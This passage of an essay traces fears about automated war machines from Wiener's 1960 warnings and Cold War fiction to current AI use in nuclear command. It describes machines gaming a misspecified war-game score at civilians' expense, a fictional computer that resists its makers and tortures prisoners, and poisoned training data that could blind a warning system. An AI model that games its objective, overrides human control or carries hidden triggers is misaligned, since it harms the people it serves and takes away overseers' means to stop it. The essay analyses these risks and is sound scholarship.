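- *misuse*: the machine works, and the people using it foresee the harm and accept it;
- *literal obedience*: the machine works and follows its instructions, but they lead to a result its makers did not want;
- *hostile will*: the machine pursues a purpose of its own, at people's expense.

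Malfunction, misuse, literal obedience and hostile will need different remedies. Engineers can deal with malfunction by adding checks, as they did after the false alarms of 1980. Laws and discipline can limit misuse. Literal obedience calls for better instructions and enough time to stop the machine. A machine with a hostile will might get round all of these remedies, so the safest course is never to give it weapons.

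Real events do not always fit neatly into these categories. The faulty chip of June 1980 was a malfunction, but the moonrise alarm at Thule was closer to literal obedience, because the radar worked and nobody had specified how the system should handle the moon.

*Fail-Safe*, with its blown condenser, is a story of malfunction. *Dr. Strangelove* is harder to classify. General Ripper misuses an emergency plan, but the catastrophe itself is a case of literal obedience, because the doomsday machine that kills everyone works perfectly and applies its rule to an attack that the American president is trying to stop.

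*Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962), a survey for the magazine *Computers and Automation*, had already sorted computer stories in a similar way. It treated domination by machines, destruction through misused technology and "literal fulfilment" as separate themes. Ascher's example of the last was a story about a railway computer that causes chaos because its program leaves out one seemingly minor detail. Stories of machines turning on their makers went back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), but she thought this was no longer a major theme. Most of the stories made people responsible for what computers did. She quoted a newspaper editorial reassuring nervous readers that "one can always pull out the plug".

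### Wiener's argument about speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, doubted that anyone would know when to pull it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science* adapted from a lecture, set out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines act much faster than people, and some of them learn, so their makers cannot always foresee what they will do.
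2. People can prevent a disaster only if they understand in time that something is going wrong. With a fast machine, they may understand only after it has finished.
3. A machine pursues the purpose its makers put into it, which may be a poor statement of what they want.
4. So before people start a machine whose actions are fast and irrevocable, they must be sure that they have given it the right purpose, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

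Wiener's evidence for the first step was a program at IBM that played draughts. It scored each possible move with a weighted sum of features of the position, such as the number of pieces. It then reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

For the second step, he compared the machine's owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel where his legs are. An off switch is no use to someone who does not know when to use it. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner, who might learn only from the unsold stock that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

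For the third step, Wiener drew on folk tales and ghost stories. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. The magic in such tales grants wishes literally, and Wiener expected similar results whenever people gave a machine a task without fully explaining what the task was for.

He then applied the argument to nuclear war. He thought learning machines might well come to decide when to push the button. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the nation. Michael Horowitz pointed to the same lack of experience in 2019, when he objected to an American dead hand.

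Suppose a war game adds one point for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracts one for each unit lost, and a machine has found two plans.

| | Enemy units destroyed | Own units lost | Score | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 60 | 20 | 40 | 100,000 |
| Plan B | 95 | 50 | 45 | 100 million |

The machine will choose plan B, because the score leaves out civilians. If the designers subtract *w* points for every million civilians killed, plan A scores 40 − 0.1*w* and plan B scores 45 − 100*w*. Even a tiny penalty, any *w* above about 0.05, reverses the choice, but someone has to think of including it. A more capable machine does not solve this problem and may make it worse, because it can examine more plans and is more likely to find one that scores well by sacrificing something the designers forgot to count.

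### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In an extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is "not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will was an illusion.

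Samuel's reply is a good answer to the fear of hostile will. He had some reason to make it, because Wiener had compared machines to the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters, and had warned that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But Wiener's main argument does not require a machine with a will. The computer in the bottle factory has no intention except its owner's. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" even support Wiener's case, since a machine told to win might derive from that instruction a step its programmer would have forbidden.

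The two men also drew opposite lessons from the same program. Samuel had written the rules by which it adjusted its weights, so in one sense everything it did came from him. But he had not chosen the final weights and could not foresee the moves that beat him. For safety, whether a programmer can foresee what a program will do matters more than whether he wrote its rules, and Wiener was right on that point. Samuel's view fits present-day AI less well than it fitted his own program, because today's systems learn far more of their behaviour from data and programmers specify far less of it.

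Samuel had not changed his mind when he looked back, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), at a 1952 paper by Wiener. In that paper, Wiener attributed the danger of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not to any independent will. Samuel thought that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and that events had largely refuted him.

That overstates the change in Wiener's views. In an interview from his last years, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he still described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness". He had also worried about literal obedience before 1952. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he warned in an unpublished newspaper article of 1949 that machines would do what people asked for, rather than what they should ask for. No government is known to have put a learning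 machine in charge of nuclear weapons by 1981, so Wiener's worst case remained untested.

### The rival computers of *Limbo*

Bernard Wolfe's novel *Limbo* (1952), published eight years before Wiener's article, depicts a world war between two computers. Wolfe named both EMSIAC after ENIAC, the American military computer first shown to the public in 1946. In the novel, specialists turn ENIAC into a chess champion and then, by the mid-1960s, succeed in adapting the method to military strategy. The EMSIACs send orders to every unit on ticker tape. In October 1972 a brain surgeon named Martine deserts in a stolen plane, smashes the printer relaying EMSIAC's orders to stop, and escapes to an island.

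When one EMSIAC goes out of action, the other stops as well. Wolfe explained that its designers had built it "to play a two-handed game, not solitaire". In *EMSIAC Wars*, an article on the novel, Ryder (2020) objects that this makes little sense, since the surviving computer should have won. He suspects that Wolfe included the flaw on purpose.

*Limbo* is hard to classify. Ryder argues that the EMSIACs are scapegoats, because people designed them and soldiers chose to obey the printed orders. Wolfe's plot supports this reading. Years later, with no EMSIAC running anything, the two sides arm themselves again and start another war, and Martine comes to see the people he knew, himself included, as "little EMSIACs". However, SF Encyclopedia's *Wolfe, Bernard* describes the war as "triggered and governed" by computers, which might suggest machines with a will.

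The war in *Limbo* is a case of literal obedience, both by the EMSIAC computers and by the soldiers who took orders from them. People built the machines to win at chess and gave them armies to use as pieces. The EMSIACs played that game, and one of them stopped when it had no opponent. Ryder is right about who deserves the blame, but misuse is the wrong category, because the people of *Limbo* did not want the ruin that followed.

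Ryder extends his argument to drones, suggesting that militaries keep a human in the loop partly so that someone can take the blame, even if that person has been trained to do what the machine indicates. This would reverse the situation in *Limbo*, where people use the machine as their alibi.

### Overruling Multivac

Isaac Asimov's short story "The Machine That Won the War" (1961) has no catastrophe. Earth has just defeated the inhabitants of another solar system, and the public credits the giant computer Multivac. Three of the men who ran the war confess to one another. Henderson, the chief programmer, did not trust the data he received and quietly corrected them by intuition. Jablonsky knew that Multivac was out of order because it lacked staff and spare parts, and he altered its results. Interesting Literature's *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov’s ‘The Machine That Won the War’* (2023)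 notes that Jablonsky, like Henderson, had felt unable to speak up.

Swift, who made the final decisions, had guessed that he was reading a "manmade interpretation of manmade data" (quoted in Literariness, *Analysis of Isaac Asimov's The Machine That Won the War*, 2021). He ignored it and tossed a coin. In the closing passage, he calls the coin a simple computing device that could "lift the load of decision from the shoulders of the executive" (reprinted in Freedman, 2024, in *Dystopian Visions*).

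Multivac is a case of malfunction, but the fault never affects the battlefield because everyone with access to the machine works around it. The men show the opposite of automation bias. The drawback is that nobody checks their private corrections, and the computer gets the credit for a victory that relied on human guesswork. Outsiders cannot tell who made the decisions, which is also true in *Limbo*, where people use a computer to avoid blame for a war.

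Asimov's story is the closest of these to what Les Earnest reported about the real command systems of the early 1960s, such as the Strategic Air Command database that nobody queried until senior officers ordered them to.

### The computer war on Eminiar VII

The *Star Trek* episode "A Taste of Armageddon" aired on American television on 23 February 1967, around the time *IF* published Ellison's story. The starship *Enterprise* visits the planet Eminiar VII, which has been at war with its neighbour Vendikar for five hundred years. The two sides fight entirely by computer, which leaves their cities intact. The machines simulate each attack and calculate who would have died, and a treaty requires those people to report to disintegration chambers.

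A simulated attack hits the *Enterprise*, and the planet's leader, Anan 7, expects the crew to report for execution too. Captain Kirk destroys the computers instead. Anan 7 protests that real bombs will follow. Kirk replies that Vendikar must be just as horrified, so both sides now have a reason to make peace.

This is misuse rather than literal obedience. The computers carry out a monstrous rule to the letter, but the rulers understand the rule, get exactly the result they expected and defend it. The essay *Star Trek (1966-69)* similarly describes the show's computers as machines that do what people program them to do, and blames their makers for any harm.

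The computers only calculate the casualties. People, including the victims who walk into the chambers, carry out the killing. Kirk's remedy is a form of deterrence because it restores the fear of real destruction that the treaty had removed. The episode ends with an offer to negotiate, so viewers never learn whether that fear was enough.

### What Ellison kept and what he changed

Ellison's story shares the main features of *Limbo*. In both works, rival powers build computers to run a world war, people hand them more and more of the fighting, and civilisation is destroyed. There is no evidence that Ellison took any of this from Wolfe. He finished his story before the *Star Trek* episode aired, although he wrote another episode for the same season.

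Ellison changed the relationship between the machines. The EMSIACs need each other as opponents, while the national AMs join together, as the American and Soviet computers do in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966). Ellison also removed the ways people could resist the machine. Martine can smash a printer, Asimov's officials can ignore a report, and Kirk can blow up a computer room. AM's prisoners live inside the machine and can die without its permission only in the few seconds before it notices that Ted and Ellen are killing the others.

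The largest change was the hostile will. AM could also be read as obeying its orders literally. People built it to kill enemies in a world war, and a machine that scored well by killing everyone would have won Wiener's nominal victory. This could explain the massacre but not the next 109 years, because no war plan would have called for AM to keep five people alive, stop them from ageing and torture them. Ted says AM hates people because they gave it the ability to think but left it trapped, with nothing to do with its creativity. He is an unreliable witness to AM's motives, but the torture is hard to explain without some such purpose.

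The other reading is misuse, which Ellison encouraged when he blamed the flaws of AM's programmers. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), a computer similarly turns murderous because its inventor has copied his own unstable mind into it. Those flaws may explain AM's cruelty, but they do not make AM a tool, because everyone who might have been using it is dead by the time of the story.

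So Ellison returned to the theme that Ascher had thought out of date, and applied it to the sort of machine the Air Force was buying. Samuel would have asked how a will could arise from a program, but Ellison doesn't explain this, and Gorrister says only that AM "woke up".

### Parts of SAGE on the film set

The real computers influenced fiction most visibly through their looks. As the Air Force closed SAGE centres, pieces of the AN/FSQ-7 went on sale as scrap, and television producers bought the panels of flashing lights. These panels appeared from September 1966 in *The Time Tunnel*, a series about a secret underground government laboratory, and later in films such as *The Towering Inferno* (1974) and *Logan's Run* (1976).

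The lights showed technicians the state of the circuits to help them find faults, but on screen they suggested that a machine was thinking. Designers kept using 1950s equipment to represent advanced or future computers long after real ones had shrunk to a single cabinet. This probably helped establish the popular idea of a powerful computer as a wall of lights in a bunker, though nobody seems to have measured whether it changed anyone's opinion about war.

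### *WarGames* and the president's question

The film *WarGames* (1983) had a more traceable effect. A teenager named David Lightman has his computer dial one telephone number after another in search of a video-game company, and he reaches a computer at NORAD. The military has put it in charge of launching missiles because too many human crews failed to turn their keys in a drill. Lightman starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. NORAD's screens show a false Soviet attack, much as its real screens did in November 1979, and the computer keeps trying to launch real missiles after he stops playing. It gives up after it has played noughts and crosses against itself, run through its war plans and found that nobody can win.

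The computer is obeying literally, because it has a game to win and does not distinguish the game from a war. It closely resembles the machine Wiener described, except that it learns its lesson in time.

The journalist Fred Kaplan describes President Reagan's response to *WarGames* in his book *Dark Territory* (2016). Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. A few days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles and arms control, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could happen. Vessey looked into it and returned a week later with his answer: "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

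Officials then reviewed the security of government computers, and in September 1984 Reagan signed directive NSDD-145. It warned that outsiders could intercept data and break into systems, and it gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, a leading role in protecting government computers. Many members of Congress disliked giving an intelligence agency that much influence over civilian systems. In 1987 they passed the Computer Security Act, which moved responsibility for unclassified civilian computers to the National Bureau of Standards.

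Specialists knew about the problem of computer security before the film. Willis Ware, a RAND engineer, had warned about the weaknesses of shared computers in a paper of April 1967, a month after the date on Ellison's issue of *IF*, and the Defense Department had opened a computer security centre in 1981. According to Kaplan, the film's writers had consulted Ware, who told them that a supposedly closed military computer might well have an outside connection, because officers liked to work from home. Reagan's question probably made his staff deal with the problem sooner.

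NSDD-145 dealt with break-ins, the part of the film's plot that Ware had thought plausible. It did not cover a computer that launches missiles by itself, which the United States did not have. The policy addressed the realistic part largely because Reagan asked an expert before acting on the film.

### Whether the images mislead

Researchers who think such stories do harm mostly object to the machines' hostile will. The political scientist Isabella Hermann argued in a 2021 article in *AI & Society* that science fiction makes its machines humanlike or independent for the sake of drama. In her view, people who take the stories literally get a distorted picture of the technology and overlook what governments and companies are doing with it, such as surveillance. In a 2018 report for the Royal Society, Stephen Cave and colleagues similarly warned that exaggerated hopes and fears could lead to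 misinformed debate and affect regulation.

A representative British survey published by Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal in 2019 gives this view some support. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. Respondents also considered eight common ideas about AI's future, four hopeful and four fearful, and only two caused more excitement than concern. But the survey did not establish that fiction was the cause. People may also worry about AI because of what they read in the news or see at work.

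Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the link more directly in a 2018 survey experiment on autonomous weapons, "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?". Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more likely to oppose such weapons. Mentioning the films in the questionnaire made no difference on its own. The association is hard to interpret, since people who already distrust armed machines may choose to watch films about them.

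Two common objections to autonomous weapons would apply even to a machine that worked perfectly and had no will of its own, so people can oppose these weapons without believing in machines like AM. In a December 2018 Ipsos poll of 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. Two-thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and just over half said that the weapons would be unaccountable.

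One argument that fiction helps is that nobody has lived through a nuclear war between two great powers, so officials and voters have little else to go on. The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave argued in 2017 that people learn from "synthetic experiences" in novels and films much as they do from real ones, even when they know the story is invented. Reagan had received years of briefings on nuclear command, but a film about a teenager, *WarGames*, prompted the question about computer security. Fiction can teach people false things in the same way, and the film could as easily have left him believing that a computer controlled his missiles.

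The kind of failure in a story affects whether its warning can be tested. In 2017 the AI researcher Stuart Russell helped to make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones kill the people they have been programmed to find. The disaster comes from human misuse rather than machine rebellion. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies autonomous weapons, criticised the film in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He thought it far-fetched that there would be no defence against the drones and that terrorists could get large numbers of them. Russell and three colleagues defended the film's warning in the same magazine. Engineers can test whether a net or a jammer stops a small drone, and governments can restrict who buys one. Ellison's story cannot be tested in this way, because he never explained how AM came to want anything.

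## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command today

As far as outsiders can tell, no country lets a computer order a nuclear launch, which is what the computer in *WarGames* tried to do. But the US military already uses artificial intelligence (AI) in and around *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), the sensors, links and procedures used to warn of nuclear attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. The public evidence is thin and comes mostly from the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* describes nuclear-armed states as consistently reluctant to disclose details of these systems.

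### In use, in development and under discussion

Much of the automation in nuclear warning is not AI as the term is now used. RSIS applies the term to systems trained on large amounts of data, rather than systems that follow rules their programmers wrote. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing American warning systems as semi-automatic, with equipment detecting and tracking possible missiles and people interpreting the results. SAGE divided the work in much the same way.

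Richard Correll, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, gave the clearest official statement about AI in March 2026, when he told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the remark as a sign of how far AI has spread. The remark shows that Strategic Command uses AI to analyse data, but not whether any of the data warn of missile attacks.

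Paul Scharre, the critic of *Slaughterbots*, and his colleague Michael Depp see less movement toward AI in nuclear command. In 2024 they argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command would bring both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they wrote that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" for the time being at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. The only nuclear use they named was defending NC3 against cyberattack.

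These accounts are compatible, because a command can rely on AI for intelligence while leaving the warning system mostly alone. Isabelle Williams makes a stronger claim in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), writing that AI already supports intelligence, cyber operations, targeting and decisions across the nuclear enterprise. But her examples are the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so they are better evidence that these uses could spread to nuclear forces than that they already have.

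Engineers are also developing AI to analyze missile-warning data. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was writing machine-learning software for the U.S. Space Force that would identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi reports both projects but does not indicate that either has reached the officers who would warn a president.

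The Pentagon also plans to join its nuclear and conventional communications more closely, according to Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association. He fears that an enemy's attack on a conventional network could look like an attack on the nuclear forces that share it, or that misconfigured software meant for ordinary operations could cause a nuclear accident.

Other uses are only proposals. Software might compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Some advocates want AI to help commanders, including the president, choose a response during an attack. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argued that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The 2019 proposal for an American dead hand had also raised this possibility. No government has publicly announced an AI system for choosing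 or carrying out nuclear strikes.

### What the promises cover

Governments have made several promises about human control, which cover different steps in decisions on nuclear use. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), promising to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to detection and assessment, but the three governments did not define which actions are "critical". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the 2022 promise and later statements.

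Britain had separately promised that June to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which does not rule out using AI in those systems.

The Trump administration renewed the American promise in May 2026, pledging to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The new wording omits the older phrase "all actions critical to". Read literally, it might require only one person somewhere in the process of informing the president, though officials may not have intended any change. Kimball notes that the 2023 draft of an American declaration on military AI, which other governments could join, contained the promise, but the current version does not.

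On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the narrowest such promise, because it does not cover the information that leads to the decision or the machinery that carries it out.

In Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. According to a summary in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, AI should also not undermine how weapons function or how crews check that an order is genuine. Encode, a campaign group that helped to draft the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section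 allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while ensuring that people keep the final authority. This overstates the section's force, because Congress wrote "should not" and called the section a "sense of Congress", a form it uses to express opinions.

A Senate defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would restrict certain uses of AI, such as deciding on a nuclear launch, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while keeping its systems controllable. He also gave it 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI operates within the chain of command.

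The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first resolution on the subject. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of all NC3 systems, with or without AI, until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

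| Commitment | Detecting and assessing | Deciding | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | "Critical" actions | Implied | "Critical" actions |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| American law, fiscal year 2025 | Not expressly covered | Implied: the president decides | Covered |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

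France, Britain and the United States therefore voted against a text that closely resembled their own promise. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three after a committee vote that October, the French delegate objected that the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word. The resolution mentions one benefit, that AI might help to verify disarmament, but none for nuclear command.

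RSIS suggests another motive, that nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. This is plausible, because a government can interpret its own promise as it likes, but others can judge its conduct against a demand from 118 countries.

At the same session, the United States also opposed a resolution on military AI as a whole, which 167 countries supported. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Britain and France did not vote against that resolution, so they probably objected to the nuclear text in particular.

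None of these promises is a treaty. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, published in November 2026 by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

### Where Russia and China stand

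Earlier in 2024, the American arms-control official Paul Dean had publicly asked Russia and China to match the Western promises, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. China partly did so that November. Scharre and Depp, who had recommended such an agreement in their 2024 article, called it a valuable first step but thought much work remained.

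In a November 2025 white paper, China's government said more generally that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must stay under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This wording could cover drones as well as missiles. Days later China abstained on the General Assembly resolution, for reasons that RSIS describes as similar to those of the other nuclear powers.

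Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference said that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, with strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. Russia has not adopted the Western wording. It opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, on the grounds that international law does not define them. It voted against the 2025 resolution because it wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the subject among themselves first.

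The Russian statement is hard to apply to Perimeter, which exists to send launch orders after the highest leaders are dead. Russian officials could argue that the leaders exercise oversight when they activate the system, and that the officers in the bunker provide the judgement. Under that interpretation, the statement would permit a launch with no living leader involved.

India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Pakistan also supports human control, although it abstained on the resolution, partly because it thought the text neglected risks outside NC3. The Arms Control Association lists no such promise from Israel or North Korea. In July 2026, the association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to implement or enforce the principle.

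### What "a human decides" leaves open

If governments keep these promises, they rule out Kahn's doomsday machine, the automatic response that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019, and a version of Perimeter without officers. This is valuable because a false warning could then lead to a missile launch only if a person believed it. The promises do much less to limit how a machine's output might convince that person, as a hypothetical case shows.

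Suppose a warning system reports submarine-launched missiles fifteen minutes from Washington. An order needs five minutes to reach the crews and take effect.

1. *Detecting.* Satellites and radars produce thousands of readings. In the first minute, software discards those it attributes to sunlight, satellites or debris and joins the rest into six tracks.
2. *Assessing.* Software combines the tracks with intelligence reports and displays "attack, 94 per cent". An officer has two minutes to examine the display, sees nothing wrong and passes it on.
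3. *Deciding.* The president has seven minutes left and sees three possible strikes. Software chose them from several hundred by estimating how many enemy weapons each would destroy. Waiting for an explosion is not on the list, because it scored badly.
4. *Executing.* The president chooses the second strike. Officers check that the order is genuine, and crews turn their keys.

The president could have refused all three strikes, so the decision was real, but nobody in the room knew which readings the software had discarded. The figure of 94 per cent might only measure how closely the tracks resembled simulated attacks in the training data, rather than the chance that an attack was under way. Yet this procedure is fully consistent with the Biden–Xi statement and with the requirement of positive human action in American law. Whether it kept the 2022 promise would depend on whether two minutes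 in front of a display count as "control and involvement".

Officials could measure how much the software influences decisions. Suppose 100 people each play the president in an exercise with identical sensor readings. Half see a list with "wait" at the top, and half see one without it. If 40 of the first 50 wait, but only 5 of the others do, the first list has raised the rate of waiting from 10 to 80 per cent. People made all 100 decisions, but whoever designed the list, or the rule behind it, strongly influenced the result.

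Presidents have always depended on other people's summaries and options, and a general can leave things out as easily as such software can. But a president can ask a general what is missing and why. Cold War planners also wrote their options in peacetime, when people had time to object, as William Odom did in 1979 to launch under attack. Kimball describes a possible menu of "adaptive targeting" moves that algorithms would devise during a crisis, so nobody in Odom's position could read it in advance.

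Williams similarly argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative article that it is unclear what would count as meaningful control if leaders relied on AI assessments, or if AI shortened the time available so much that they could not keep up without it.

### Better warning, or errors that nobody can trace

AI could nevertheless improve the president's position. The imaginary detector described earlier gave about 36.5 false alarms a century. If an AI filter rejected nine in ten of the false alarms and one in 100 real attacks, false alarms would fall to about 3.65 a century. The chance that any given alarm was real would rise from 2.7 per cent to about 21 per cent, so most alarms would still be false.

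Faster software could also give leaders more time to think. With a fifteen-minute warning and five minutes to transmit the order, software that cut the assessment from five minutes to one would leave the president nine minutes to decide instead of five. But the president gains this time only if commanders pass it on. They might instead use the speed to run operations faster, as Kimball fears, or regard launching on warning as safer and rely on it more.

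The filter's benefit also depends on how officers respond to it. If officers caught 95 per cent of false alarms before the filter was introduced, 1.8 a century got past them. If they come to trust the filter, which removes 90 per cent of false alarms, and catch only half of the rest, 1.8 a century will still get past them and a mistaken launch will be no less likely. The result would be worse if the false alarms that the filter missed were the most convincing ones.

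AI will probably do better at some tasks than others. Recognising a missile is a reasonable job for machine learning, because armed forces have recorded many test launches. Judging whether a launch is an attack is harder because, as Agahi points out, it requires an understanding of the political and military situation that a system may lack. Even a perfect missile detector would not have settled the Norwegian alarm of 1995, because a rocket really had been launched.

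RSIS also warns that a system trained on so little real data could do well in simulations and still fail in a crisis. An enemy might tamper with the training data so that the system ignored a particular threat, and the change could go unnoticed until that threat appeared.

Engineers would have trouble tracing such errors in a trained model. In June 1980 they traced a false warning to one chip, but no single part of a trained model corresponds to a mistake, and replacing the model may introduce new ones. Faults in older systems were not always easier to trace, and the one in November 1979 remains unexplained.

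Officers were able to dismiss the alarms of 1979 and 1980 without knowing the cause because they could compare the displays with the sensors and with each other. Software that combined every source into one picture and sent it to every post could remove both checks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first headed the Pentagon's joint AI centre, has warned that using AI to combine data may give leaders false confidence in what they see.

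This evidence best supports using AI to reject false tracks or identify failing sensors, provided that officers can still see the original readings. There is least support for using it to judge an enemy's intentions or draw up a president's options, because there is little data to train it on and no time to find out that it is wrong.

### Fail-safe reviews and other proposals

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out new *fail-safe reviews*. These are independent, periodic examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to minimise the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. They cover far more than the Cold War fail-safe rule for bombers.

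Williams gives two main reasons for new reviews. First, earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgement was central, and that engineers could test a technology adequately before using it. She argues that these assumptions may no longer hold with AI. Second, the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI.

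The proposal has some historical support. Because he had to satisfy a safety board, Les Earnest discovered that noise on a dead telephone line could send a "fire" command to the Bomarc missile. Reviewers today could run old false alarms, such as the moonrise of 1960, through new software and see whether officers still question the result. They could also test how a list of options affects the people who choose from it. A government can do this without waiting for a treaty, but its rivals would probably never see the results, and a later software update could make the results out of date.

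Kimball proposes firmer limits, which would physically disconnect early-warning AI from the authority to launch and keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets. The disconnection would prevent a fault like Bomarc's, in which a false command goes straight to the weapon, but software could still influence a launch by misleading a president. The limit on targeting addresses that danger more directly, since it would stop software from drawing up the president's list of targets. Kimball also wants nuclear powers to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation, which would reduce the time pressure that makes people depend on the software.

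Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn the general principle of human control into working safeguards. Such agreements look unlikely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and the NPT conference ended in May without a consensus document.

Perry World House is more hopeful about agreement on AI than on other nuclear subjects, because governments already worry about the technology. The centre argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years, despite the usual objection that AI changes too fast for diplomats. Because much of the technology is commercial, negotiators could refer to its public testing standards without revealing secret programmes.

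Experts have suggested that the United States and China begin with red lines around nuclear systems and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. The hotline would be easier to check than the red lines, because operators at each end could test it every day, while neither government can see from outside how much of the other's warning information comes from software.

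## AI advice and targeting in present wars

Outsiders cannot check how much officers rely on software in nuclear command, but evidence is beginning to emerge from conventional war. In 2026 the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report prepared with AI, and American missiles hit an Iranian school that an AI system had reportedly recommended as a target. As far as is known, people made the decisions in both cases.

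### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, people follow a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, as pilots did in a simulator when they believed a false engine-fire warning. In an *error of omission*, they miss a problem because the machine did not alert them.

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others monitored the instruments themselves. When the computer failed to report an event, the students who had it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, against about 3 per cent for the students without it. When the computer made a wrong recommendation, students followed it in roughly two-thirds of cases,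 although the instruments contradicted it and the students knew the instruments were reliable.

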